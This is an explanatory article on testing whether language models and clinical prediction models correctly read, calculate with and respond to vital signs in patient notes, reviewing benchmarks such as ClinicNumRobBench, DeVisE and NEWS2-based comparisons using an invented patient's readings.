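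How a model splits numbers into tokens matters most when it adds long numbers. *IGC* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B groups digits in threes from the left. The token 123 therefore means 123 hundreds in 12345 but 123 tens in 1234, so the digits don't line up. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) traced addition errors to such misalignment and to mistakes in carrying, even in frontier reasoning models. Vital signs rarely cause this problem because none has more than three digits before the decimal point.

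The model also has to match each number to the right measurement and unit. In the invented note, 88 is the systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two pressure values, and it is dangerously low. An oxygen saturation of 88 would also be low, but a heart rate of 88 would be normal. Only the surrounding text identifies the measurement. The unit matters too, because a temperature of 40.6 is an extreme fever in Celsius but is not a plausible body temperature in Fahrenheit.

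Finally, the model has to compare the value with a normal range, which can vary by patient. A resting heart rate of 124 is high for a 67-year-old but ordinary for a newborn.

### Four operations on the invented patient

Suppose the invented patient's note also includes readings from the ambulance and from triage.

| Time | Place | Heart rate | Blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:10 | Ambulance | 108 | 112/70 |
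| 14:40 | Triage | 118 | 96/58 |
| 15:20 | Admission | 124 | 88/50 |

An evaluator can use these readings to test four operations separately.

| Operation | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | What was the heart rate at 15:20? | 124 |
| Calculating | What was the mean arterial pressure at 15:20? | 62.7 |
| Comparing | When did the systolic pressure first fall below 100? | 14:40 |
| Counting | How many readings have a shock index above 1? | 2 |

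Mean arterial pressure estimates the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat. It is the lower (diastolic) pressure plus a third of the difference between the two:

50 + (88 − 50)/3 = 62.7

Doctors who treat shock commonly aim for a mean arterial pressure of at least 65 mmHg. The shock index is the heart rate divided by the systolic pressure, and a high value can signal blood loss or severe infection. The patient's index was 0.96 in the ambulance, 1.23 at triage and 1.41 (124/88) at admission, so two of the three readings are above 1.

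A model can perform some of these operations correctly and fail at others. If it confuses "first below 100" with "lowest", it will answer 15:20 instead of 14:40. Counting is the most demanding because one mistake can make the total wrong. If a model handles each reading correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all ten readings right about 82% of the time (0.98^10).

Calculating also depends on knowing the formula. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) examined a benchmark of 55 medical calculators applied to patient notes. The model GLM-4.6V answered 51.9% of the questions correctly without the formulas and 81.5% when the prompt included them. Many of its apparent calculation errors were therefore failures to recall the formula. The benchmark's code also contained more than 20 errors, including a misspelt field name that caused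 one score to wrongly omit the points for liver disease.

Software can do the arithmetic instead, but it still needs the right numbers from the note. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 1,100 questions from a corrected version of the same benchmark. Of the 146 wrong answers, 80 came from extracting the wrong information and 66 from faults in the calculation software, which a language model had written.

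### ClinicNumRobBench

The most direct test of all four operations is ClinicNumRobBench, from April 2026. Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, built it from the vital signs of 200 emergency patients in MIMIC-IV. Each patient had between one and 50 sets of readings, and the researchers presented the same readings in three forms:

- structured data, with a labelled field for each value
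- fixed sentences, with the same wording for every set of readings
- note style, with wording taken from a large collection of patient descriptions

To create the note-style version, the researchers started with about 180,000 texts, including exam questions and published case reports. They used GPT-4.1-mini to locate the vital signs and kept 2,300 texts in which it had found all five, with wording that matched the original. They then replaced the numbers and units with those of the MIMIC patients. The resulting texts are more varied than a fixed sentence, but much of their wording comes from edited text rather than notes a doctor wrote in a hurry.

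The questions came from 42 templates, and software calculated the answers. There were 240 questions on finding, 600 on calculating, 383 on comparing and 201 on counting. These add up to 1,424, but the paper gives a total of 1,624. The difference does not affect the scores, which the researchers report separately for each operation. Their count of 17 models includes Qwen3-8B twice, the second time with its reasoning mode switched on.

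Every model had to reason step by step and then give its answer in a set format. These are GPT-5's scores, in percent:

| Operation | Structured data | Fixed sentences | Note style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | 100 | 100 | 98.75 |
| Calculating | 97.33 | 98.00 | 93.50 |
| Comparing | 86.67 | 84.75 | 72.22 |
| Counting | 78.61 | 79.60 | 62.19 |

Putting the numbers into sentences made almost no difference to the model's performance, but varying the sentences lowered it, especially when the model had to use many readings at once.

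The score for finding is the most relevant to an admission note, which often has only one set of vital signs. GPT-5 got 3 of the 240 questions (1.25%) wrong in note style. A set of vital signs includes six numbers, counting systolic and diastolic blood pressure separately. If the model misread each number independently at this rate, about 7% of notes with one set would have at least one misread value.

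Models that are stronger in general use did not always do better on this test. GPT-4.1-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode all beat GPT-5 at comparing, in all three forms. In note style, GPT-4.1-mini scored 83.03% and GPT-5 scored 72.22%, but GPT-4.1-mini had an advantage because the researchers had kept only texts in which it could find the vital signs. It had no such advantage on structured data and still scored higher than GPT-5, 95.30% to 86.67%.

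The scores also provide little evidence that tokenisation causes the errors. Llama 3.1 8B scored 18.36% at comparing with structured data, while Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model from the same family, scored 93.74%. Qwen3-8B, which splits numbers into single digits, scored 94.33% with reasoning and 71.28% without it.

Some of the lower scores on the note-style texts may come from the test itself. Nguyen and colleagues checked 100 of the filled-in texts by hand and found 96 correct. If one set of readings in 25 contains a fault, a question that covers ten sets has about a one in three chance of including a faulty one. Most of these faults would probably be in measurements irrelevant to the question, but they would still affect comparing and counting more than finding, and GPT-5's scores show that pattern. The note-style texts were also longer, averaging 1,480 tokens against 551 for the fixed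 sentences.

### Abbreviations and missing units

Nguyen and colleagues ran a cleaner test of format on the counting questions. They started with the fixed sentences and changed one thing at a time, such as replacing "heart rate" with "HR" or leaving out the units. This test did not include GPT-5. These are the scores of four of the models, in percent:

| Model | Full names and units | Abbreviations | No units | Both changes | Note style |
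|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.79 | 33.29 | 39.76 | 30.81 | 30.85 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 59.70 | 53.53 | 57.71 | 44.78 | 38.36 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 82.59 | 81.08 | 82.08 | 80.60 | 63.18 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.09 | 80.82 | 81.76 | 79.15 | 71.64 |

Abbreviations did more harm than missing units, and the combination was worse than either change alone, probably because the name and the unit both help to identify a number. A model that doesn't recognise "HR" can still use "bpm" to identify the number in "HR 124 bpm", but it has no unit to rely on in "HR 124".

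The two changes together lowered the score of Google's small Gemma model as much as the full note style did. They lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score by only about 3 points, while the full note style lowered it by more than 10. Most of the stronger models' loss must therefore have another cause, such as longer text, more varied wording or faults in the test. Asking doctors to write out units would help weak models a good deal but strong ones only slightly.

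The researchers call the effect of changing the order or punctuation negligible, which is true for most models. But Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini lost 6 points when the punctuation changed, about as much as it lost with abbreviations.

### The first time a value falls below a threshold

Questions about the first time a value fell below a threshold were the hardest kind of comparison for nine of the 14 models with detailed results on the fixed sentences. Llama 3.1 8B got 20.83% of them right, compared with 46.88% for questions about the highest value. To answer them, a model has to go through the readings in order, apply "below" in the right direction and stop at the first match, whereas it can find the highest or lowest value by checking the readings in any order.

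This matters for patient care because low blood pressure and low oxygen saturation are both dangerous. But not all language models have this difficulty. GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode answered all of these questions correctly in the fixed sentences. Both did worse on questions about the highest and lowest values, scoring 91 to 94%. Ties may explain the lower scores. If a patient's saturation was 100% at three different times, the question about the highest value has three right answers, and a scoring rule that accepts only one time would mark the other two wrong.

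The scoring was also strict for calculations. Most of those questions asked for one decimal place, so the expected shock index for the invented patient would be 1.4. A model that answered 1.41 would be marked wrong, although a doctor would not consider that a misreading.

### Medical fine-tuning

A hospital might expect a model with extra medical training to be better with vital signs. Nguyen and colleagues compared six medical models with the general models from which their developers had started. These are the scores on structured data, in percent:

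| General model | Medical version | Comparing | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma | 63.45 → 1.56 | 41.79 → 15.92 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MediPhi | 53.26 → 29.50 | 55.22 → 15.92 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Meditron3-Qwen2.5 | 67.36 → 36.29 | 60.20 → 50.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meditron3-Llama | 18.36 → 2.35 | 15.92 → 15.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | UltraMedical | 18.36 → 27.23 | 15.92 → 31.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Huatuo-o1 | 18.36 → 49.61 | 15.92 → 35.32 |

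MedGemma's 1.56% accuracy is worse than chance. No patient had more than 50 sets of readings, so picking one at random would be right at least 2% of the time, and much more often for patients with few readings. An inability to compare numbers can't fully explain such a low score, so MedGemma probably often failed to return a usable time at all. It could read the values, since it found 97.5% of them when asked directly. A hospital couldn't use its answers whatever the cause, but a formatting fault may be much easier to fix than an inability to compare numbers.

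UltraMedical and Huatuo-o1 are the exceptions. Their developers trained them on examples of worked reasoning, which may have preserved or improved their handling of numbers. In note style, however, UltraMedical fell behind Llama 3.1 at both comparing and counting, and Huatuo-o1 kept only a small lead. At calculating, UltraMedical scored 42.67% and Huatuo-o1 52.17%, well behind Llama 3.1's 66.33%.

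All six medical models are small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The results are a good reason to test a medical model before trusting it with numbers, but they don't show that medical training would harm a much larger model.

### Laboratory results in 2024

In an earlier study, *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) tested a simpler kind of comparison. They created the MIMIC-CDM dataset from the records of 2,400 emergency patients with appendicitis, pancreatitis, or an inflamed gallbladder or colon. They gave models a laboratory result with its reference range and asked whether the result was below, within or above the range. The models didn't need to search a note or know what was normal.

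They still did badly. These are the shares of low and high results that each model classified correctly:

| Model | Low results | High results |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 26.5% | 50.1% |
| OASST | 70.2% | 77.2% |
| WizardLM | 45.8% | 24.1% |

Guessing among three answers would be right a third of the time, so two of these six scores are worse than chance. All three models were versions of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. The rules for MIMIC data at the time kept the researchers from sending records to outside services, so they couldn't test GPT-4.

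The study mainly tested diagnosis. The models started with the history of the illness and had to request examinations, laboratory tests and scans. They reached the right diagnosis in 45.5 to 54.9% of cases, and in 58.8 to 67.8% when they received all the information at once. Doctors who were given full information on a sample of 80 patients averaged roughly 90%. Removing the normal laboratory results generally improved the models' diagnoses. This fits with their difficulty telling normal results from abnormal ones, although a shorter prompt may also have helped.

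These results are out of date. ClinicNumRobBench has no identical question, but GPT-4.1-mini answered every "first below" question in the fixed sentences correctly, which shows that later models can compare a number with a threshold.

### Models newer than GPT-5

Two studies from 2026 tested newer models on vital signs and laboratory results over time. Both used structured data from intensive care patients in MIMIC-IV and offered four possible answers to each question, so guessing would score 25%.

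The best model tested in *CLIR-Bench* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 mini, scored only 50.15%. It was right 58% of the time when it had to locate an event such as the start of a sustained abnormal period, and 63% of the time when it had to find one measurement at the moment another reached its highest or lowest value. These two percentages are imprecise, because they are consistent with only 60 questions of each kind.

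*ViSTA* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reported much better results from GPT-5.6 Sol, which answered 90.51% of 2,200 questions correctly when it received the readings as text and 84.24% when it received them as charts. Gao and colleagues had to rebuild the questions because they could not reproduce the original inputs, so the rise from 50% to 91% reflects different questions as well as a better model. Some questions also required a forecast, such as the range of the next reading, which a model can get wrong even if it has read every number correctly.

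GPT-5.6 Sol was less impressive at predicting outcomes from the same kind of data, so a model can read the numbers well and still make limited use of them in a prediction. Its AUROC for acute kidney injury on the second day in intensive care was 0.738, while an LSTM (an older type of neural network) trained for the task reached 0.779.

Newer models have also worked from patient notes, but only to do calculations. Krohn-Grimberghe gave GPT-5.2 the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V had got wrong even with the formulas and further guidance. GPT-5.2 solved 140 of them using search and other tools. At least 19 of the 58 remaining errors were due to faults in the benchmark.

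Nobody appears to have tested a model newer than GPT-5 on the same vital signs written in different formats. The leading models of late 2026 probably make fewer errors than GPT-5 did, but nobody has published how much accuracy they lose when the vital signs come from an ordinary note instead of tidy data.

### Running the test on a hospital's own notes

A hospital can test whether its own model reads vital signs correctly in its own notes. The test needs a clinician to check the results and someone who can extract data from the record system.

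1. **Collect the formats.** Take about 200 recent admission notes from different departments and list the ways in which staff write vital signs. Include abbreviations, missing units, both temperature scales and tables pasted from other systems.
2. **Insert known values.** Replace the vital signs in these notes with values from the structured record, and keep a plain structured version for comparison. Include dangerous values as well as normal ones. A clinician should check a sample, because a fault in the test looks just like an error by the model.
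3. **Write the questions.** Cover finding, calculating, comparing and counting, and let software work out the answers. Give the formula and the threshold in the question, specify the rounding, and leave out questions with tied answers. If the hospital's notes usually have one set of vital signs, most of the questions should be about finding values and comparing them with a range.
4. **Run the model as the hospital will use it.** Keep the same version, settings and note length. Ask each question several times, since a generative model's answers can vary.
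5. **Compare the answers in pairs.** Count the questions that the model gets right with structured data and wrong in the note. Record separately whether it missed the value, took the wrong measurement, confused the unit, made a calculation error or gave an unusable answer.

If a model makes no errors on n independent questions, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence), so a perfect score on 300 questions only rules out error rates above about 1%. The hospital should repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the model or a department changes its note template.

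## Testing whether the prediction responds to dangerous vital signs

A model can read a temperature correctly and still give it no weight in the prediction. Doctors who reviewed cases for van Aken and colleagues in 2021 found that life-threatening vital signs, such as a temperature above 105°F (40.6°C), did not raise CORe's predicted risk of death. The invented patient's temperature is above that threshold, at 105.1°F.

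The paper doesn't report how often this happened. The researchers linked it to BERT's known difficulty processing numbers. But CORe outputs only a probability, which doesn't show whether the model processed the temperature incorrectly or processed it correctly but didn't use it in the prediction.

Preparing notes for a model sometimes removes the vital signs. *Benchmarking LLMs for Predictive Applications in the Intensive Care Units* (2025) set out to predict an abnormal shock index, but removed all digits and all words of one or two letters from the doctors' notes. This would have deleted both the labels and the values in "HR 124" and "BP 88/50". An evaluator should therefore check the exact text the model receives before testing how the model responds to it.

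### Why a model may ignore a value it has read

Extreme values are rare in hospital data. The MIMIC-III training set had about 33,000 discharge summaries, so if one patient in 1,000 had a temperature above 105°F, the set would include about 33 such patients. At the average death rate of about 10%, three or four of them would die. If the fever doubled the risk, about seven would. So few cases give a model very little to learn from, especially if doctors write temperatures in several ways.

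This should matter less for a generative model. Its training text probably includes many medical pages that describe such a fever as dangerous, so it doesn't have to learn this from one hospital's patients.

The prediction also depends on the rest of the note, which can reduce the influence of the vital signs. Phrases such as "metastatic cancer" are strong clues to the risk of death, and even irrelevant text can have an effect. *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (2026) describes 44,000 simulations in which language models scored the risk of psychiatric hospitalisation. Adding clinically irrelevant details shifted the scores in nearly all settings, and a few details were enough.

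Treatment can also make a dangerous vital sign look safe in the records. According to *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards*, patients who deteriorate tend to do better if they get appropriate treatment early. Suppose that 40% of patients with an extreme fever would die without treatment, but quick treatment reduces this to 12%. A model trained on their records would learn a risk of 12%, barely above the average of 10%. That prediction is accurate for patients who get the usual care, but using it to decide who needs that care would be dangerous.

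### Changing one value at a time

A counterfactual test shows whether a vital sign affects the prediction, whatever the reason. Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025), in *DeVisE*, a paper they revised in 2026, ran such a test on eight language models, using prompts alone. It works as follows:

1. Take an admission note and record the model's prediction. The researchers used 1,001 notes from intensive care patients in MIMIC-IV, which they created from discharge summaries with van Aken and colleagues' method.
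2. Find the vital signs. Llama 3.3 70B extracted them from the physical examination, and the researchers corrected the roughly 5% of values that it got wrong.
3. Replace one value and leave the rest of the note alone. The researchers divided the possible values of each vital sign into bands, from very low to very high, and drew new values at random from each band. They used a file-comparison program to check that nothing else had changed.
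4. Give the model the changed note with the same prompt, and compare the two predictions.

This produced 166,731 single-variable changes. Of these, 141,706 were to vital signs, counting systolic and diastolic blood pressure separately, and the rest were to age, gender or ethnicity.

The researchers also made a template version of each note with only those three facts and the vital signs. In one example, the raw note describes a woman with advanced lung cancer who is short of breath and has an oxygen saturation of 94% on five litres of oxygen. The template keeps the 94% but leaves out the cancer and the supplemental oxygen.

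The models predicted death in hospital and length of stay in intensive care. About 7% of the patients died. The researchers excluded anyone who died or left intensive care within 24 hours, so the test doesn't include the patients who deteriorated fastest.

The paper's own example raises a heart rate from 89 to 120. Each band has a severity of 0 for normal, 1 for low or high, and 2 for very low or very high. A heart rate of 89 is normal. The paper's text calls 120 "high", but its table puts everything above 110 in the "very high" band. The change in severity is therefore

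2 − 0 = +2

and the predicted risk of death should rise. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues use three main measures of the response:

- **Label flips** are the share of changes that alter the model's most probable answer. If the risk of death rises from 30% to 38%, the answer is still survival, so there is no flip. A rise from 45% to 53% is a flip.
- **Correct direction** is the share of changes after which the predicted risk moves the same way as the severity. Both of those rises count, and so would a rise from 30% to 30.1%.
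- **Monotonicity** measures whether larger changes in severity have larger effects on average. The researchers average the change in predicted risk for each severity change from −2 to +2. The averages should never fall from one step to the next, and they should be negative when the patient gets better and positive when the patient gets worse. That makes eight checks, and the score is the share that the model passes.

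A change from 89 to 60 leaves the severity at 0, so neither a rise nor a fall in the predicted risk is correct. Such changes are still a useful control because the prediction should hardly move.

### How eight language models responded

These are the results for predicting death, in percent:

| Model | Correct direction, raw | Correct direction, template | Flips, raw | Flips, template | Monotonicity, raw | Monotonicity, template |
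|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 73.1 | 90.1 | 0.9 | 32.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Meditron3-Phi4 (medical) | 69.8 | 90.9 | 0.6 | 26.6 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 72.4 | 90.7 | 1.8 | 25.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.5 | 88.3 | 15.0 | 29.5 | 62.5 | 87.5 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B (medical) | 54.8 | 82.4 | 4.0 | 10.4 | 75 | 87.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.7 | 89.7 | 1.4 | 16.3 | 100 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 64.6 | 82.4 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 100 | 75 |
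| GPT-4.1-mini | 62.9 | 88.3 | 7.1 | 33.3 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| Average | 67.1 | 87.9 | 4.4 | 21.9 | 90.6 | 92.2 |

The models usually moved the predicted risk in the expected direction when given only the template. With the raw note, they did so about two thirds of the time, compared with half for random guessing. OpenBioLLM did only slightly better than guessing.

The models apparently did detect the changed numbers in the raw notes. For every model except GPT-4.1-mini, Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues could also measure perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. Perplexity rose as the new value moved further from the original severity, in raw notes as well as templates. A model can assign a number low probability without connecting it to the risk of death, so this fits the idea that models detect some values but don't use them in their predictions.

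A model can also score high for correct direction while responding very weakly. Phi-4 had the best score on raw notes, 73.1%, and passed all eight monotonicity checks, but its predictions hardly moved. The researchers measured the size of the change with KL divergence, which describes how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Phi-4's average on raw notes rounds to 0.00, while a shift in risk from 50% to 55% gives 0.005. The monotonicity checks compare averages over thousands of changes, so a model can pass them even if the difference for a single patient is too small for a doctor to notice.

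Flip rates are misleading when a model gives nearly everyone the same answer. When given the raw notes, Phi-4 was right about only 28% of patients. Since only 7% died, it must have wrongly predicted death for at least 65% of all patients. When given the templates, gpt-oss-120b predicted survival for almost all patients, as its other scores show. Its accuracy was 93%, the same as if it had predicted that everyone would survive. Its flip rate of 1.6% therefore isn't evidence of a stable judgment about each patient.

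Llama 3.3 reacted strongly but erratically. It changed its answer after 15% of the edits to raw notes but passed only five of the eight monotonicity checks. Its predictions also shifted a good deal when the severity had not changed.

A hospital that chose a model by accuracy could easily get one that responds poorly to dangerous vital signs. OpenBioLLM had the second-highest accuracy on raw notes, 82%, but the worst score for changing its prediction in the correct direction.

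For length of stay, the models' predictions moved in the expected direction after 65.2% of changes to raw notes and 81.0% of changes to templates. These scores are harder to interpret because the test treats a longer stay as the expected result of worse vital signs, but patients who die soon after admission have short stays.

None of the eight is a leading model of late 2026. Newer models may respond better, but a hospital can't assume this from their higher scores on other tests.

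### Models that never had to read a note

Some models other than language models also respond weakly to dangerous vital signs. *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (Pias, Afrose and colleagues, 2025) tested models that predict death in hospital from structured data on the first 48 hours of intensive care. The researchers excluded all notes.

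To create 177,495 test cases, the researchers started with five real patients from MIMIC-III who had survived and whose readings were all in healthy ranges. They replaced one or more of these readings with other values, mostly dangerously high or low ones, for the whole 48 hours and left the rest of the record unchanged. They varied blood pressure, blood sugar, breathing rate, heart rate and temperature, and in separate cases the patient's level of consciousness.

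The researchers made another 12 cases by gradient ascent. This method calculates which small change to a healthy patient's readings would most increase the model's error, makes that change and repeats the process. The resulting readings show a patient deteriorating over the 48 hours in a way that is hard for the model to detect.

The headline result is that the models missed 66% of the critical cases. The rate depended heavily on the model and the kind of case. These are the shares that three of the models recognised:

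| Model | One reading changed | Several readings changed |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 37.7% | 6.2% |
| LSTM | 37.8% | 45.7% |
| Channel-wise LSTM | 22.4% | 69.3% |

Logistic regression gives each input a fixed weight, so a higher temperature either always raises the predicted risk or always lowers it, even though very high and very low temperatures are both dangerous. In this model the weight for temperature was negative, so a fever lowered the predicted risk. When all six vital readings were dangerously high, the model predicted a lower risk for each case than for the healthy patient it came from.

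An LSTM is a neural network, so it can learn that both very high and very low readings are dangerous. But neither the ordinary LSTM nor the channel-wise version, which first processes each measurement separately, recognised dangerously high temperatures. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, responded better to some other readings but also failed to recognise dangerously high temperatures.

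These models received the temperature as a number in its own field, so they didn't have to pick it out of a sentence. The failure that doctors saw in CORe may therefore have come more from the training data than from trouble interpreting numbers in text. Pias and colleagues found that most readings in that data were near the middle of the range and that readings from patients who died looked much like those from survivors.

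The researchers tried to correct this by adding artificial death cases to the training data and by giving real ones more weight, but neither helped much. Both methods start from the deaths already in the data, so they can't supply many of the extreme values that are missing.

The 66% is not a rate of missed deaths on a ward. All but the 12 gradient cases came from five survivors, and doctors reviewed only 18 cases. For the others, the researchers assumed that the model should predict death if a reading stayed dangerous. Nobody knows how many patients with one such reading and an otherwise healthy record would die. Channel-wise LSTM had to predict a risk of at least 22% to count as recognising a case, and the true risk for some of these patients may be lower. Even so, a model should not lower its predicted risk when several readings become dangerous at once.

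Pias and colleagues thought that language models would probably recognise obvious dangers because they learn from more than patient data. Virginia Tech reported in *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations* that the group was also testing language models on urgent tasks such as detecting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection.

### How much a dangerous value should matter

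To judge whether a model's response is too small, an evaluator needs an independent idea of how dangerous each value is. NEWS2, a British early warning score, provides one. Its bands are in *The NEWS scoring system* (2017) from the Royal College of Physicians. The invented patient scores as follows:

| Measurement | Value | NEWS2 band | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 26 | 25 or more | 3 |
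| Oxygen saturation | 91% | 91% or less | 3 |
| Extra oxygen | None | Room air | 0 |
| Systolic pressure | 88 | 90 or less | 3 |
| Heart rate | 124 | 111 to 130 | 2 |
| Consciousness | Alert | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 40.6°C | 39.1°C or more | 2 |
| Total | | | 13 |

*NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) calls for an urgent response at a total score of 5 or 6, and for an urgent or emergency response by a team that includes staff with critical care skills at 7 or more. The invented patient scores 13 out of a possible 20, far above the higher threshold. The points for heart rate and systolic pressure alone rose from 1 in the ambulance to 4 at triage and 5 at admission.

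The evidence for NEWS2 is good. In its report on the score, the Royal College of Physicians (2017) describes a test of the original version, which had the same thresholds, on almost 200,000 sets of vital signs from a British hospital. The original version was better than 33 other early warning scores at identifying patients who would have a cardiac arrest, go to intensive care unexpectedly or die within 24 hours. NEWS2 is still in use, and the British reference site Primary Care Notebook's *National Early Warning Score (NEWS)* notes that national guidance on sepsis now includes its thresholds.

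The treatment problem also applies to NEWS2. The Royal College of Physicians warns that it is hard to evaluate an early warning score without accounting for how quickly and how well staff respond to it. If staff rescue most of the patients with high scores, the scores will look like false alarms.

NEWS2 also affects how to interpret the 2021 temperature finding. A temperature of 105.1°F adds only 2 points, so a patient with otherwise normal measurements would be in the lowest risk group. Changing the invented patient's temperature to normal would lower the total from 13 to 11, which still calls for an emergency response. A small change in the predicted risk of death could therefore be reasonable in either case, but no change, or a change in the wrong direction, would still be a fault.

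The Royal College of Physicians explains that the score gives a single extreme value so little weight because one seriously abnormal vital sign rarely occurs alone. A patient with a high fever usually also has a fast pulse or fast breathing. The college had earlier treated any single measurement worth 3 points as equivalent to a total of 5. It dropped this rule after a study found that it would increase the workload by 40% and detect only 3% more bad outcomes. Staff still have to urgently review a patient with a 3-point measurement on the ward.

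A test that changes several related vital signs together is closer to what happens in real patients than a test that changes only one. It can also start with a sick patient's readings and improve them. *Vital Trace* (2026) uses these recovery tests on recorded measurements. It raises a mean arterial pressure below 65 to 75, raises an oxygen saturation below 92% to 95%, and lowers a breathing rate above 24 to 20. Other changes improve laboratory results. The predicted risk should fall after each change.

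The invented patient meets all three of those conditions. With a blood pressure of 105/60 (a mean of 75) and the other two improvements, the patient's NEWS2 total would fall from 13 to 6. If a model's predicted risk hardly changed after all three improvements, that would be much harder to defend than a weak response to temperature alone.

Missing values need separate treatment. Of the notes that Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues used, 27% had no temperature. *Unknown is not normal* (2026) warns against treating a missing measurement as normal, because this can put a patient in too low a risk group. If the invented patient's note left out breathing rate, oxygen saturation and blood pressure, the remaining values would add up to only 4 points, which is in the lowest group. If it left out only the temperature, the remaining values would add up to 11, so the total would be above 7 whatever the temperature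 was. An evaluator should use notes of both kinds and check whether the model identifies those where a missing value could change the answer.

### Where DeVisE and NEWS2 disagree

The bands in DeVisE and NEWS2 agree closely for heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation. For systolic blood pressure, they often conflict:

| Systolic pressure | DeVisE band | DeVisE severity | NEWS2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
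| 70 or less | Very low | 2 | 3 |
| 71 to 89 | Low | 1 | 3 |
| 90 | Normal | 0 | 3 |
| 91 to 100 | Normal | 0 | 2 |
| 101 to 110 | Normal | 0 | 1 |
| 111 to 119 | Normal | 0 | 0 |
| 120 to 139 | High | 1 | 0 |
| 140 to 219 | Very high | 2 | 0 |
| 220 | Very high | 2 | 3 |

A systolic pressure of 130 is not a sign of acute illness, though it may matter for the long-term risk of heart disease. The average in the DeVisE notes was 128.9, so the typical patient starts in the "high" band.

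This can make a sensible model look wrong. If an evaluator raises the invented patient's systolic pressure from 88 to 145, DeVisE classes the change as a deterioration because the severity rises from 1 to 2. Under NEWS2, the patient's score falls by 3 points, which is an improvement. A model that lowered the predicted risk of death would be consistent with NEWS2 but fail the test. The reverse happens when the pressure falls from 129 to 92, which is an improvement under DeVisE but a 2-point deterioration under NEWS2.

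NEWS2 doesn't score diastolic pressure, because the Royal College of Physicians found that it adds nothing to the assessment of acute illness. Systolic and diastolic pressure account for 61,790 of the 141,706 vital-sign changes in DeVisE, or 44%. The reported scores for correct direction combine all the vital signs, so they may understate how often the models responded sensibly.

The temperature bands also differ. DeVisE counts 95.0°F (35.0°C) as normal, but NEWS2 gives that temperature 3 points, more than it gives any fever. DeVisE calls a temperature very high only from 104.0°F (40.0°C), while NEWS2 gives its maximum of 2 points for fever from 39.1°C.

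An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by testing only changes that clearly make the patient better or worse according to both NEWS2 and a clinician. For example, lowering the systolic pressure from 115 to 80 is a good test, but raising it to 145 is not.

### When the new value contradicts the note

Changing one number in a raw note can make it contradict the rest of the note. Suppose the history in the invented patient's note includes "high fever and shaking chills since yesterday", and the evaluator changes only the temperature, from 105.1°F to 98.6°F. A doctor would not rule out an infection, because paracetamol might have brought the fever down or someone might have typed the wrong number. The doctor's estimate of the risk would fall only a little, and a similarly small drop in the model's predicted risk would be reasonable.

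Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues changed only the value in the physical examination. The new value could contradict other text in a raw note, but a template has no other text. These contradictions may explain some of the difference between their results for raw notes and templates. They suggest instead that other information in the raw note dilutes the importance of the vital signs. Their results don't show how much each effect contributes.

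Some of the new values were also implausible. The researchers drew them evenly from each band, and the lowest band for oxygen saturation runs from 1% to 91%, so more than half of the possible values in it are 50% or less. The lowest band for temperature starts at 70°F (21°C). If a note describes a patient who is sitting up and talking, a saturation of 12% is almost certainly a mistake, and it may be better for a model to disregard it than to predict death.

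An evaluator can compare predictions on three versions of the same note to test whether a model is ignoring a vital sign or reasonably discounting a value that conflicts with the rest of the note. The first version is the original. The second changes only the vital sign, to a value that doctors see in practice. In the third, a clinician also edits the related text, for example by replacing "high fever and shaking chills" with "no fever or chills". If the prediction changes only in the third version, the model may have been relying on the description or discounting a number that didn't fit it. If the prediction doesn't change in either edited version, the model is probably ignoring the fever.

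The evaluator should also make a few irrelevant edits, such as changing the day of the week the patient arrived. If these change the predicted risk as much as a dangerous heart rate does, the response to the heart rate may just be noise.

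## Finding missed risk factors and missed diagnoses

A model can mishandle a risk factor by failing to find it, misreading it, giving it the wrong weight, or failing to combine it with other facts. All four errors can produce the same wrong prediction, so an evaluator needs a separate test for each.

Suppose the invented patient's surgical history includes "splenectomy 1998", the removal of the spleen. People without a spleen are much more vulnerable to some bacterial infections, so doctors treat a high fever in such a patient as an emergency even if the patient looks well.

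| Failure | What the model does | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Not found | Leaves the splenectomy out of a list of risk factors | Ask for the list, then ask about the spleen directly |
| Misread | Treats the operation as planned, or as a relative's | Ask whether the fact is current, past, denied or about someone else |
| Wrong weight | Lists the splenectomy correctly but predicts the same risk without it | Delete it from the note and compare the predictions |
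| Not combined | Treats the splenectomy as equally important with and without a fever | Compare four versions of the note |

The evaluator should get the prediction first and ask the questions in a separate session, because a question about the spleen could change the prediction. A correct answer shows only that the model can find the fact when asked. A model can also use the splenectomy without reporting it, leaving it off its list but predicting a lower risk once the evaluator deletes it from the note. With an encoder model, the evaluator has to use edited notes for all four tests.

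The test for combining facts needs some arithmetic. Suppose a model predicts these risks of death for the four versions:

| | Spleen present | Spleen removed |
|---|---|---|
| No fever | 4% | 5% |
| High fever | 12% | 15% |

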